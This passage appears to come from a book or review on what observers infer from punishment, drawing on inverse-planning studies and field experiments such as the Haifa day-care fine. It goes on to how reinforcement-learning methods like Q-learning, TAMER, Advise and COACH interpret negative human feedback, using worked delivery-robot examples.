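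The weights *s*, *b* and *j* represent the authority's motives. Selfishness, *s*, and concern for justice, *j*, run from 0 to 1, and bias, *b*, runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Because *O*(*p*) is negative, an authority with a negative *b* prefers penalties that hurt the offender more, while one with a positive *b* wants to spare the offender.

Only *J*(*p*) depends on how wrong the act was. An authority with a *j* of zero would be as likely to choose a given penalty for jaywalking as for murder, so an observer who knew that *j* was zero could learn nothing about the act from the penalty.

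People don't always choose the option they score highest, so the authority picks each response with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*p*)). The constant *β* sets how reliably the authority picks the higher-scoring option. If two options' scores differ by 1, the authority picks the better one 88% of the time when *β* is 2, and 50% of the time when *β* is 0.

The observer then works backwards using Bayes' rule. If *w* is the wrongness of the act,

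P(*w*, *s*, *b*, *j* | *p*) ∝ P(*p* | *w*, *s*, *b*, *j*) × P(*w*, *s*, *b*, *j*)

The last term is how plausible the observer found a particular combination of wrongness and motives before seeing the penalty. The term before it is how likely an authority with those motives would have been to choose this penalty for that act. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that all the possibilities add up to 1, gives how plausible the combination should seem afterwards. The observer revises all four beliefs together, so their conclusions about the act depend on what they thought of the authority, and vice versa. Earlier formal models treated a penalty as evidence about the norm or the punisher, but not both.

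None of this requires authorities to choose penalties in this way. The model describes how observers imagine them choosing, and observers may be wrong.

### One penalty, two conclusions

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. A pupil sells sweets in the playground, and the head teacher excludes them for a week. Suppose every head teacher is either just or biased. The table gives the probability that each kind would impose a penalty this harsh.

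| | Selling sweets is wrong | Selling sweets is not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Just head | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Biased head | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A parent who knows that the head is just, but has no idea whether selling sweets is wrong, starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is. A just head would exclude a pupil with probability 0.8 if selling sweets were wrong and 0.1 if it were harmless, so the exclusion raises the parent's probability to (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89. If the parent knows that the head is biased, it rises only to 0.56, because a biased head is almost as likely to exclude a pupil for something harmless as for something wrong.

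Most parents don't know which kind of head they have. Suppose they think the two kinds are equally likely, and one parent is almost sure that selling sweets is harmless, with only a 0.05 chance that it is wrong. For this parent, the probability that a just head would exclude the pupil is (0.05 × 0.8) + (0.95 × 0.1) = 0.135, and the probability that a biased head would is (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.95 × 0.4) = 0.405. The exclusion is three times as likely to come from a biased head, so the parent's belief that the head is just falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The parent's belief that selling sweets is wrong rises only from 0.05 to 0.12.

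Another parent has seen children fall out over sweet money and puts the probability that it is wrong at 0.95. By the same calculation, this parent's trust in the head rises from 0.5 to 0.61. If the head had been lenient, the sceptical parent's trust would have risen to 0.59 and the other parent's would have fallen to 0.32. Whatever the head does, they lose legitimacy (the belief that an authority is unselfish, impartial and well-meaning) with one of the parents, even though neither parent has made a mistake in reasoning.

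### Tests in imaginary societies

People already have opinions about most real offences, so Radkani and colleagues made up societies, acts and penalties. In one scenario, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". In Study 1, 358 American adults read six such scenarios. Some described the authority as caring about justice or not particularly caring. Others described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong or harmless, and one kind gave neither detail. Participants rated the act and the authority before they knew the authority's response, and again after imagining each of the three possible responses.

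Participants who knew nothing about an act and believed that the authority was just rated the act 1.3 points more wrong, on a seven-point scale, if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. This difference was about twice the average across all conditions. It shrank by almost half when the authority didn't particularly care about justice, and by more than three-quarters when participants already believed that the act was harmless.

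Participants also changed their beliefs about the authority. If they thought the act was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing. If they thought it was harmless, they rated the punisher about 1.5 points less concerned with justice. They also suspected that authorities who punished harmless acts were biased against the offender, and that authorities who ignored wrong acts favoured the offender.

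*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), an earlier version of this study with 100 people, found that opinions of the authority changed most when it ignored a very harmful act and only a little when it punished one. Participants tended to assume from the start that authorities care about justice, so doing nothing could lower their trust more than punishing could raise it.

Study 2, with 535 participants, varied the relationship between the authority and the offender. People learned more about the act when the offender's ally punished it or the offender's competitor did not. Similarly, a football coach who drops her own daughter from the team for missing practice gives the other players better evidence that practice matters than if she had dropped a girl she disliked. The effect was clear when participants knew nothing about the authority's concern for justice, but narrowly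 missed statistical significance when they knew the authority was just.

The 361 people in Study 3 read about authorities who would gain or lose something by punishing. The more an authority's choice went against their own interests, the less selfish and the more just they seemed. Participants also thought authorities who responded unfairly were more selfish, which the model did not predict. Participants may think of unfairness as a kind of selfishness, while the model treats the two as separate motives.

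Radkani and colleagues tested how well the model generalised by setting its constants using only Study 1 data and then predicting the results of Studies 2 and 3. They compared it with simpler models that predicted each belief separately, either from the harm to the offender alone or from that harm and the authority's gain or loss. The table shows the correlations between the predicted and actual changes in belief.

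| Belief | Inverse planning | Better of the two simpler models |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| The authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| The authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

These are strong results for predictions about new participants in new situations. But they are correlations between averages, so the model could fit well even if few individuals reason this way. The simpler models also could not make the effect of a penalty depend on trust in the authority. The model's better predictions are therefore good evidence that beliefs about the act and the authority affect each other, but weaker evidence that people combine them by anything like Bayes' rule.

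The participants also had an easier task than most observers, because they were told in the scenarios whether the authority cared about justice. A parent at a real school has to judge that from gossip and a few assemblies.

### Repeated punishment

Study 4 looked at whether people agree more as they see more of the same evidence. One group of 57 people read that daxing was harmful and wrong, and another 56 read that it was harmless. A third group of 52 learned nothing about daxing but read that the authority cared about justice. All three groups then read that the authority had harshly punished somebody for daxing on each of four consecutive days.

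Radkani and colleagues combined these groups into two simulated societies. One contained people who thought daxing was wrong and people who trusted the authority. After four punishments, the two groups were only 0.05 points apart on how wrong they thought daxing was and 0.3 points apart on how much they thought the authority cared about justice.

The other society contained the people who thought daxing was wrong and those who thought it was harmless. After watching the same punishments, the two groups were 2.0 points apart on daxing and 1.7 points apart on the authority's concern for justice. The second division was new, and the researchers had told neither group anything about the authority. The members of these societies never met, so the experiment doesn't show whether talking to each other would have narrowed or widened these gaps.

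The effect of repeated punishment depends partly on what people think an unjust authority would do. In the head teacher example, the sceptical parent's belief that selling sweets is wrong rises to 0.49 after four exclusions, because the parent thinks a biased head would exclude pupils for harmless acts only 40% of the time and so would be unlikely to do it four times in a row. If the parent instead thinks a biased head would exclude 90% of pupils whatever they had done, four exclusions raise that belief only to 0.08, and trust in the head falls to 0.03.

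Some participants in Study 1 scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures deference to authority and the desire to punish people who break social norms. Before seeing any punishment, they trusted the invented authorities more than other participants did and judged the acts more wrong. These differences remained after the authority harshly punished a somewhat wrong act, and they persisted or grew when the researchers used the model to simulate four more punishments.

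Punishment in these experiments never led people to think better of the act, but it has done so elsewhere. Radkani and Saxe describe a study from the early 2000s in which young adults learned about penalties for sharing music files. When the penalties were more severe, those who had never shared files thought sharing was more unethical, while those who had shared files thought it was less unethical. Radkani and colleagues suggest that to explain results like the second one, the model would need to include observers who believe that an authority can benefit from suppressing acts that are morally right. For example, someone who reads that a dictator has jailed a journalist for an article may well think more highly of the article.

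### Punishers who expect others to judge them

If onlookers judge punishers by their penalties, a punisher can take this into account when choosing one. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, model such a punisher. The punisher weighs the direct effects of each option on themselves, the offender and society, and then adds *r* × P(*impression* | *p*), where *r* is how much the punisher cares about observers' opinion and P(*impression* | *p*) is the probability that observers who see penalty *p* will form the impression the punisher wants. The punisher estimates this probability by imagining what observers would infer from the penalty.

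The 2022 model helps explain why paying people to punish can make them less willing to do it. In experiments by Rai, people were less willing to punish an unfair stranger if they would be paid a small amount for it. People who imagined reporting a colleague for insider trading were also less willing to do so for a small reward than for none, but a very large reward made them willing again. According to the model, a small payment makes the punisher look selfish, and the money isn't worth the damage to their reputation.

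Other researchers found that people punished more often when they were watched by someone who would later decide whether to trust them with money. This effect was smaller if they had already had a chance to show their generosity by helping someone. The model reproduces all of these patterns, but Radkani and colleagues chose its settings by hand to show that it could, so this was a weaker test than the one used for the model of observers.

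A punisher like this still uses the penalty to send a message, but the message is about the punisher and meant for onlookers. This might be why the German children in Twardawski and Hilbig's experiment spent extra coins on punishment when only a bystander would find out. They may have wanted the bystander to know that sharing unfairly was wrong, or that they were the sort of people who act against it.

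### Punishment as a sign of harm

People may infer something more specific from a penalty than that the act was wrong. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw investigated this in four experiments in *Crime Because Punishment?*, the published version of which reports 890 participants in total.

Participants in the first experiment read about aliens who "blick" and "gomp". Some learned only that the aliens punish one of these acts and not the other. Of these participants, 90% thought the punished act was morally worse and 92% thought it was more harmful. Learning that the aliens dislike anyone who does one of the acts had nearly as strong an effect.

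Other participants compared an act that the aliens punish but don't dislike with one that they dislike but don't punish. They divided almost evenly over which was morally worse, but 65% said the punished act was more harmful and only 19% chose the disliked one. In the second experiment, 63% of people making the same comparison said the disliked act was more disgusting, and 15% chose the punished one. So people seem to take punishment as a sign of harm in particular, perhaps because they assume that a society would not bother to punish an act that hurts nobody.

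The participants probably relied on this one fact because they knew almost nothing else about blicking. The effect was much smaller for real acts. In the fourth experiment, people rated how harmful four illegal acts were, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely), after reading that most places do or don't punish them.

| Act | Most places punish it | Most places don't |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a switchblade | 47 | 35 |
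| Bringing firewood from elsewhere into a state park | 42 | 32 |
| Taking a shortcut across private land | 33 | 28 |
| Taking home something an employer is throwing away | 23 | 21 |

Only the differences for switchblades and firewood were clearly larger than chance would produce. In the third experiment, information about punishment affected ratings for firewood but not for illegal sports betting. This is roughly what inverse planning predicts, because most people have an opinion about gambling but few have thought about the dangers of firewood.

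Onlookers also draw conclusions when nobody is punished. Bregant and colleagues describe an earlier study in which most children aged five to eight said that stealing was not bad in a world where thieves are never punished. They also describe work by Kenworthey Bilz, who found that punishing an offender raises the victim's social standing and lowers the offender's.

They worry that when a regulator lets a bank settle a case without admitting wrongdoing, the public will conclude that the bank did less harm than it seemed. They didn't test this, and Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe's model suggests that it depends on what people believed beforehand. Someone who was already sure that the bank had ruined people would be more likely to lose faith in the regulator.

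### Whether onlookers change what they do

If the inverse planning model is right, a penalty should be better evidence of a norm when the punisher has no personal grievance. A victim may punish out of anger over lost money, but an uninvolved person has less reason to punish unless the act was wrong. *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) tested this prediction and measured how onlookers behaved afterwards.

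In their first experiment, 122 students at Zhejiang University read about a player who had given away only 20 of 100 points. Someone had then told the player, "You are selfish. You shouldn't think only of yourself." Half the students believed the victim had sent this message, and half believed a third party had. The students then played a similar game with no risk of punishment, in which they could give away up to 50 points. Those who had read the third party's message gave an average of 37 points, compared with 31 for those who had read the victim's.

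In the second experiment, 120 students read either that most victims or that most third parties had paid to fine an unfair player. They could then give another student up to five lottery tickets. They gave an average of 4.6 tickets after reading about third parties and 4.1 after reading about victims.

Students who had read about punishment by a third party also expected other people to be more generous, and students with higher expectations gave more. Their beliefs about what other people would *approve* of had no detectable effect on their own giving. They may therefore have given more because they learned that people usually share, rather than that failing to share is wrong. Neither experiment included a group that read about no punishment, so the results don't show whether punishment by a victim makes onlookers more generous, less generous or neither.

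### How offenders interpret their own punishment

Offenders have more reason than onlookers to think the punisher is at fault. Many start out almost sure that what they did was harmless, as the parent was about selling sweets, and are more likely to lose trust in the punisher than to change their minds about the act.

de Vel-Palumbo, Twardawski and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Making sense of punishment*, studied how nearly 1,200 people explained a punishment of their own, either real or imagined. They asked whether the punisher was trying to repair the offender's relationship with the community, to hurt the offender, to serve themselves, to help the victim or to protect society.

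They first surveyed 218 people who had recently received a penalty from a police officer or a court official, often for a traffic offence. People who felt the official had treated them with respect were more likely to think the official wanted to put things right between them and the community, and those who thought this were more motivated to change. People who thought the official wanted to hurt them reported more antisocial behaviour since the penalty. But the behaviour could have affected their view of the official, since someone who is still breaking the law may remember the official less kindly.

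In one experiment, 474 people imagined that they had kept tips meant for their colleagues in a café, and that the manager had withheld their tips for one shift or for a month. If the manager was polite about it, participants were more likely to think that the manager wanted to repair the relationship and less likely to think that the manager wanted to hurt them. They also accepted the penalty more readily and were slightly more motivated to change. Participants found losing a month's tips less acceptable than losing one shift's, but the length of the penalty didn't affect what they thought of the manager's motives or how motivated they were to change.

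In a third study, 285 people imagined failing a course because they had cheated on an exam. They accepted the penalty more readily if the instructor was known for caring about students rather than for wanting to hurt them. Their motivation to change was about the same in both cases.

The last study, run in a Munich laboratory, used real money. A referee took six points from each of 199 people who had contributed less than they could to a shared pot, and either kept the points or divided them among the whole group. The participants then played another round, knowing there would be no punishment.

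As de Vel-Palumbo and colleagues expected, participants were more willing to accept the penalty when the points went to the group than when the referee kept them. But they then contributed less to the pot, an average of 6.3 points compared with 8.4. This conflicts with the finding by Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue that punishment is less effective when it benefits the punisher.

The researchers suggest that people who saw their lost points go to the other players felt they had already made amends. Participants' answers about whether the penalty was meant to compensate the others fit this explanation, though the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the surprising result. If they are right, an offender can think well of the punisher, accept the penalty as fair and still conclude that the matter is closed. It is therefore risky to treat an offender's good reaction to a penalty as proof that it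 worked.

### Fines that parents treated as a price

The best-known field example of a penalty with the wrong effect comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pick-ups for four weeks, then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. After another 12 weeks, the centres removed the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

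| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the fine was removed. If parents had responded only to the cost of being late, lateness should have fallen when the fine began in week 5 and returned to normal when it ended in week 17.

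Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine how managers would respond to lateness. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so for all they knew the centre might eventually expel their child. Once the manager had responded with a small fine, parents could assume that nothing worse would follow. Suppose a parent values an extra half-hour at 20 shekels but comes on time because they fear an unknown penalty that feels as bad as losing 30. If the parent now believes that a fine of 10 is the worst that can happen, being late is worth 20 − 10 = 10 shekels, so the parent comes late. Removing the fine doesn't bring the old fear back. Lateness also rose gradually over three or four weeks, as it would if parents were testing how much the centre would tolerate.

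Under this explanation, parents could care only about their own payoffs. They use the penalty to predict future penalties, not to judge right and wrong. In the earlier example of a colleague who breaks a rule at work, a fine of 1 worked because it was evidence that people minded more than the colleague had thought. The fine in Haifa may have been evidence that the managers minded less than parents had thought.

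Bregant and colleagues describe the more familiar interpretation, that the fine turned an obligation to teachers into a service parents could buy. The amount may have encouraged this because it was close to the going rate for childcare. Babysitters in Israel charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded when parents arrived but not what they believed, so their data can't show which interpretation is right.

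It is also uncertain how common the effect is. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) turned the study into an online survey, *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, in which people imagined being the parents. They expected to be late less often under a fine and to return to their old habits once it was gone. Metcalf and colleagues also found no sign that the fine changed how people thought about the moral or social side of being late. But people who imagine a fine may say what they think a fine is supposed to do, whereas the parents in Haifa had 12 weeks to learn from experience what they could get away with.

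Even a tiny fine can support a norm. Bregant and colleagues cite Patricia Funk's research on Swiss cantons that once fined people for not voting, usually about a dollar or less. When five cantons repealed these laws, turnout fell by 6 to 10%. Few people can have been voting just to save a dollar, so Funk argues that the law mattered because it expressed a civic duty. But the turnout figures don't show what people inferred from the repeal. Some may have stopped voting because they no longer saw it as a duty, and others because they took the repeal as a sign that nobody minded any more.

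## Four ways a learning algorithm can read a negative signal

A teenager whose parents take away their phone for a week can ask them what they meant by it. A learning algorithm responds to a penalty only in the way its designers chose, so they have to decide beforehand what the penalty will change.

Suppose a delivery robot is moving around a garden, and its owner has a remote control with two buttons, "good" and "bad". The robot has a policy, its current rule for choosing actions. When it turns onto the lawn, the owner presses "bad". This is evaluative feedback, because the owner has judged the action without indicating what the robot should do instead. Engineers have built learning algorithms that treat such a press as a negative reward, as a label, as a comparison with the robot's usual performance, or as a clue to a rule the owner has in mind.

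### A cost to add up

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The most literal way to use the owner's remote control is to make each press a reward, say +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". *Q*-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each signal *f*, it makes this update:

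new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (*f* + *γ* × *V*(*s*′))

*V*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the situation the robot ends up in. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and *α* sets how far one signal moves the estimate.

Suppose that crossing the lawn brings the robot to a gate worth 3, that *γ* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.5, and that the old estimate for crossing is 0. After the owner presses "bad", the new estimate is 0.5 × (−1 + 2.7) = 0.85. The estimate rises despite the owner's disapproval because the robot treats the press as a loss of 1 to weigh against the gate's discounted value of 2.7. The parents in Haifa may have reasoned in the same way about the fine for lateness. A signal of −4 would have lowered the estimate to −0.65, so an owner training this kind of learner has to get the size of each penalty right.

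Some projects have made this work. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes a 2011 project in which Pilarski and co-authors used a person's feedback as the reward for a learning algorithm, counting silence as a reward of zero. According to the survey, the algorithm learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent.

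People also tend to give feedback that misleads a learner that simply maximises reward. Ho and colleagues imagine a dog, Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. Suppose a step forward earns 1, a step back loses 0.5 and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9. When Fido is one step from the door, he can gain 1 by going in, which ends the lesson, or (−0.5 + 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 2.1 by stepping back and forward for ever. If he maximises reward, he never goes in. The owner could prevent this by punishing backward steps more heavily or by saving the biscuits for the house. The researchers ran three sets of experiments in which people trained virtual dogs. People responded to single actions in the first set, to a dog that improved according to a script in the second, and to algorithms that actually learned in the third. They were strongly biased towards signalling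 which actions were correct, as if the learner would infer their intent, and that kind of feedback can leave a reward maximiser repeating a loop like Fido's. The bias appeared in all three sets, even though some of the algorithms in the third treated feedback as reward.

A method called TAMER avoids Fido's problem by leaving out the future. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action leads before judging it. Their learner therefore predicts the trainer's feedback for each available action and takes the action with the best prediction. If *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) is the prediction and *h* is the feedback that arrives, the simplest version of the update is:

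new *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) = old *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (*h* − old *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*))

After one "bad" with *α* at 0.5, the prediction for crossing the lawn falls from 0 to −0.5. If the prediction for the gravel path is still 0, the robot takes the path, however valuable the gate is. When the trainer is silent, TAMER makes no update, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied.

TAMER still depends on the size of the signal, so praise can act as a penalty. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot with a burst of presses totaling 5 for staying still, and with presses totaling 3 for moving forward. If the trainer later gives a single +1 for staying still and *α* is 0.6, the prediction for staying drops from 5 to 2.6, so the robot moves forward. These numbers are invented, but researchers produced this effect with a real robot when they compared TAMER with a later method.

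### A label on the action

A label has no size. It says only that an action was right or wrong. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed an algorithm called Advise that treats a press as a label which may be mistaken. *C* is the probability that a label is correct, and Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is a good one is then:

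*C*^Δ ÷ (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

If labels are correct 80% of the time, one "wrong" lowers the probability that an action is right from 0.5 to 0.2, and a second lowers it to about 0.06. If labels are correct only half the time, the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many labels arrive. When the trainer knows only one best action for each situation, labels on the other actions also affect the probability, so "wrong" for walking on the lawn is also evidence that walking on the path is right.

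The robot may also be learning from other rewards, such as points for prompt deliveries. For each action, Advise multiplies the probability based on those rewards by the probability based on the labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The owner's disapproval is therefore not part of the total that the robot maximises, so the robot can't offset it with rewards from the gate.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. They labeled the best action in every situation by hand, and a simulated teacher gave these labels to the learner with a set error rate. A score of 0 means the learner did as well as it would have without feedback. With perfect labels after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while a learner that added the feedback to the game's own points scored 0.54 and 0.11. When only 55% of the labels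 were correct, Advise scored −0.01 in Pac-Man and the other learner scored −0.47. When half the actions were labeled and 80% of the labels were correct, the two scored about the same in Pac-Man.

These results show how well the method works when feedback consists of labels with random errors. Advise also had the correct value of *C*, which is unknown for a real owner. A real owner's errors may not be random, because the owner may have a good reason to call an action right on Monday and wrong on Friday.

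### A comparison with the learner's usual performance

A piano teacher who praises a beginner for getting through a scale may frown when an advanced pupil plays it the same way. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people also adjust their feedback to the learner's skill when they train machines. Participants had to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

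The dogs' routes were scripted. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the roundabout route, and people praised or blamed its first step depending on what their dog had done before. The average feedback for that step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

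MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the *advantage*, a quantity that was already familiar in reinforcement learning:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the learner's average return in that situation under its current policy.

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes to the house, worth 2, 4 and 6 to its owner. At first it nearly always takes the worst route, so its average is about 2. When it tries the middle route, the owner signals 4 − 2 = +2. Weeks later, the robot nearly always takes the best route and its average is about 6. If it now takes the middle route, the owner signals 4 − 6 = −2.

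A learner that averages these two signals as reward records 0 for the middle route, the same as if it had received no feedback. A learner that reads them as advantages can fit both to a route worth 4 (2 + 2 = 4 and 6 − 2 = 4). The feedback on the best route also changes, from +4 when it is a rare success to 0 when it has become routine. To a reward maximiser, it then seems that the best route no longer earns any reward. MacGlashan and colleagues mention that an earlier program, which learned from people's reactions in an online chat room, had trouble with feedback that dwindled in this way.

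Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does not calculate what each route is worth. It uses the signal to adjust the policy directly:

new *θ* = old *θ* + *α* × *f* × ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) ÷ *π*(*s*, *a*)

*θ* stands for the numbers that determine the policy, *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability of the action, and ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) is the direction of change in *θ* that makes the action more likely. A positive signal moves the policy in that direction, and a negative signal moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability stops common actions from becoming more likely merely because they get more comments. In a standard set-up with two possible actions, a signal of −2 with *α* at 0.1 lowers the probability of an action from 20% to about 15%. When the trainer is silent, *f* is zero and the policy doesn't change.

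The researchers used COACH to train a wheeled robot with a camera in five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the simpler behaviours but tended to lose old ones as it learned new ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both algorithms worked.

Timing was also a problem, because people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging and this robot chose an action every 0.033 seconds. By the time a signal arrived, the robot had chosen 6 to 24 more actions. MacGlashan and colleagues assigned each signal to the action 6 steps earlier and let it affect the actions before that one less. Any of these methods can learn the wrong thing if it assigns a negative signal to the wrong action.

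The dog experiment is better evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour than that it equals the advantage. The roundabout route was no better or worse than usual for the "alright" dog, so its advantage was about zero. If feedback equalled the advantage, people should have left the slider near the middle, but their average response was −18.3. The "good" dog had done better before, so it should have drawn the harshest response. Its average was milder than the "alright" dog's, though that difference could be chance. Some participants may have been judging the dog against the best possible route, and others may have been losing patience with a dog that made the same detour for the third time.

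### A clue to the rule

The owner may have pressed "bad" because of a rule that applies well beyond this lawn. A learner can start with several possible rules and ask how likely the press would be under each of them:

P(*rule* | *feedback*) ∝ P(*feedback* | *action*, *rule*) × P(*rule*)

Suppose the robot is considering two candidate rules, "keep off the grass" and "keep off the flowers", and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It crosses a bare stretch of lawn, far from any flowers, and the owner presses "bad". An owner who cares about the grass would press it nine times in ten. An owner who cares only about the flowers would press it one time in ten, perhaps by accident. The probability of "keep off the grass" rises to (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

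The robot now assigns a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to a "bad" on a lawn it has never visited, up from 0.5. Advise, which evaluates each action in each situation separately, would still give 0.5.

If the robot had driven through a flowerbed in the middle of the lawn instead, both rules would have predicted a "bad" equally well, so the probabilities would not have changed. The press would have confirmed that this was the wrong place to drive without showing why. An owner who wants to teach the rule should therefore wait for a case where the two rules predict different feedback.

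Ho and colleagues use a formula of this kind for a learner that infers intent, but with complete policies instead of rules. The inverse planning model of how onlookers interpret a penalty uses the same calculation, except that the onlookers are also unsure of the punisher's motives. The robot in this example assumes its owner is trying to teach.

The table compares what the methods do with one "bad", with silence and with a signal twice as large.

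| Method | One "bad" | Silence | A signal twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q*-learning | A cost, which later reward can outweigh | A reward of 0 | Twice the cost |
| TAMER | A lower prediction for that action | No update | A prediction that falls further |
| Advise | Evidence that the action is wrong | No update | No difference, unless it counts as two labels |
| COACH | The action becomes less likely | No update | A larger change in the policy |
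| Inferring the rule | Evidence for rules that forbid the action | Evidence, if the model covers silence | Depends on the model of the person |

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies these older methods by what they do to the reward. It describes TAMER as reward replacement, because the learner maximises predicted approval instead of a task reward. It classes policy shaping and COACH as "reward-adjacent guidance", because they act on the policy and leave the reward unchanged. None of these methods is reward shaping in the strict sense, which means adding a bonus to an existing reward. Bahrpeyma considers their main theoretical contribution to be the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

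*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) still treats ratings as sums, but in a more elaborate way. Each rating, from 1 to 10, covers a short stretch of behaviour, and a model learns to assign a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the rating. The paper treats comparisons between two stretches as preferences instead.

### Signals with more than one source

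Each of these methods assumes that every press means the same kind of thing, which the evidence about human punishment makes doubtful.

The size of a penalty may not measure how much harm the act did. In the dice game, people responded more to luck than to the other player's choice. An owner might likewise press "bad" harder when a careful robot is unlucky and hits a flowerpot than when a reckless one just misses it. Anger also made people more severe in the slider experiment. A learning algorithm can ignore size altogether, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which presents a later version of COACH where a signal can only be −1, 0 or 1. But then an owner who saves the hardest presses for real dangers can't convey how serious they are.

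Silence after a correction may mean that the owner thinks the robot has learned the lesson, or just that the owner has walked away. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two robots learning and asked how they would help. Some described holding back on purpose, which the researchers count as a teaching signal, used to encourage independence or to check whether the robot has finished learning. The participants said what they would do but never taught a robot.

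People also pay to punish offenders who will never find out, so some penalties aren't meant as lessons. Pressing "bad" as retribution is still useful to a learner, because it shows which act the person thinks was wrong, even though they weren't trying to change anything. Pressing it out of general bad temper may show nothing about the act. For example, an owner who has just had an argument might press "bad" in response to whatever the learner does next.

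The better design would therefore estimate where each press came from along with what it says about the rule:

P(*rule*, *source* | *press*) ∝ P(*press* | *rule*, *source*) × P(*rule*) × P(*source*)

Suppose 70% of the owner's responses are lessons that follow the pattern above, and the other 30% come from a bad mood, in which the owner presses "bad" half the time whatever the robot does. The probability of a "bad" on the bare lawn is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if the rule is "keep off the grass", and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 if the rule is about flowers. One "bad" press now raises the probability of the grass rule to 0.78 instead of 0.9. If the robot has heard shouting and puts the chance of a bad mood at 80%, the press raises it only to 0.58.

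The difference is greatest when an owner jabs the button five times in a row. Advise, with *C* at 0.8, would count the presses as five separate labels and put the probability that the action was right at about one in a thousand. A learner that considers the source can treat the burst as a single response and a sign that the owner is angry.

What the robot updates should then depend on the source of the signal. A lesson should change its estimate of the rule. A signal that means "worse than you usually do" should move its policy back towards its usual behaviour, without making the action forbidden. Retribution should count as evidence that the owner thinks the act was wrong, but the size of the punishment shouldn't determine how far the robot goes to avoid the act. A bad mood should change only what the robot expects from the owner for the next hour.

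People already do something like this with language. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe models of a listener who infers both what a speaker thinks and whether the speaker is being polite. Such a listener does not take "Your poem wasn't bad!" to mean that the poem was good. Ho and Griffiths argue that findings like those about virtual dogs should encourage engineers to build learners that infer a person's teaching strategy as well as their goal.

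Some direct evidence suggests that human trainers mix their standards. Hilpert and colleagues found that people sometimes compared a robot with its own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot") and sometimes with what the task required ("it fails to even touch the box"). A learner that assumed only one of these standards would misread part of the feedback. Mixed standards may also be why the averages in the dog experiment don't match the advantage.

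### When the model of the person is wrong

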